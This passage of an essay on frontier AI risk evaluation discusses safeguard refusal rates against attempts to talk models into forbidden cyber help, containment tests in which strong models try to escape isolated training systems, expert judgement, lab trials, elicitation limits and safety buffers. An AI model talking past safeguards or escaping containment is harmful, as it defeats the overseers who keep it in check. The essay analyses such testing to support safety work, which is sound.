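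Safeguards don't remove the need for rule-out reasoning, because somebody has to show that they work. On OpenAI's set of attempts to talk a model into forbidden cyber assistance, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%, which leaves 8.5% for Astra's other layers of protection to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to escape from the isolated systems in which it trains new ones. If they fail, OpenAI has evidence that its containment holds, but only against attackers no better than those teams. The next model may be better, so this test needs a margin too.

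A second replacement is expert judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the work of an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. Experts can consider things no benchmark measures, such as whether a model notices that a project is going wrong. But these experts worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

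Developers can also run trials with people, for example by comparing how well novices carry out laboratory work with and without a model. Such trials come closer to the real harm than a written test does. In biology, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't show that it is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. If the best model's horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a year-long trial. A reassuring result would then need an eightfold margin to apply to the models in use when it came out.

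### How much a failure is still worth

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Testers have no principled way to know that they elicited the model's best performance, and later training, tools or ways of using the model may let it do what it failed to do in the test. On this view, failing even a thorough test is not by itself strong evidence that a model lacks an ability.

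A model's failure on a test can inform a safety decision even though it doesn't prove that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has such an ability. With good elicitation, a model that has the ability fails the test 5% of the time, and one that lacks it fails 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to 1.5%. With poor elicitation, the failure rates might be 60% and 95%, and a failure would lower the chance only to 14%.

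The developer can estimate part of this by taking tasks that a model has solved under the best known conditions and counting how often the standard test misses them. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the test would miss The Last Ones every time. This check can't reveal an undiscovered elicitation method, so the objection still partly holds. It is strongest for autonomous systems, which could themselves find new ways of using their abilities.

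A narrower claim is easier to support. To show that no attacker can use a model to take over a defended network, testers must account for everything anyone might try. They have much less to account for if they claim only that an attacker who spends less than $1,000 is unlikely to succeed with today's tools, and they can spend the $1,000 themselves to test it. This narrower claim becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, because the same $1,000 then buys more computing.

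A safety claim based on a model's failure has to hold for longer if the developer can't act after release. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) argued that evaluations could use smaller buffers if developers monitored how people improved their models and responded to what they found. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add restrictions when someone finds a better way to elicit its capabilities. If it publishes the model's weights, it can't take back the copies, so the buffer has to cover every improvement people make for as long as they use the model.
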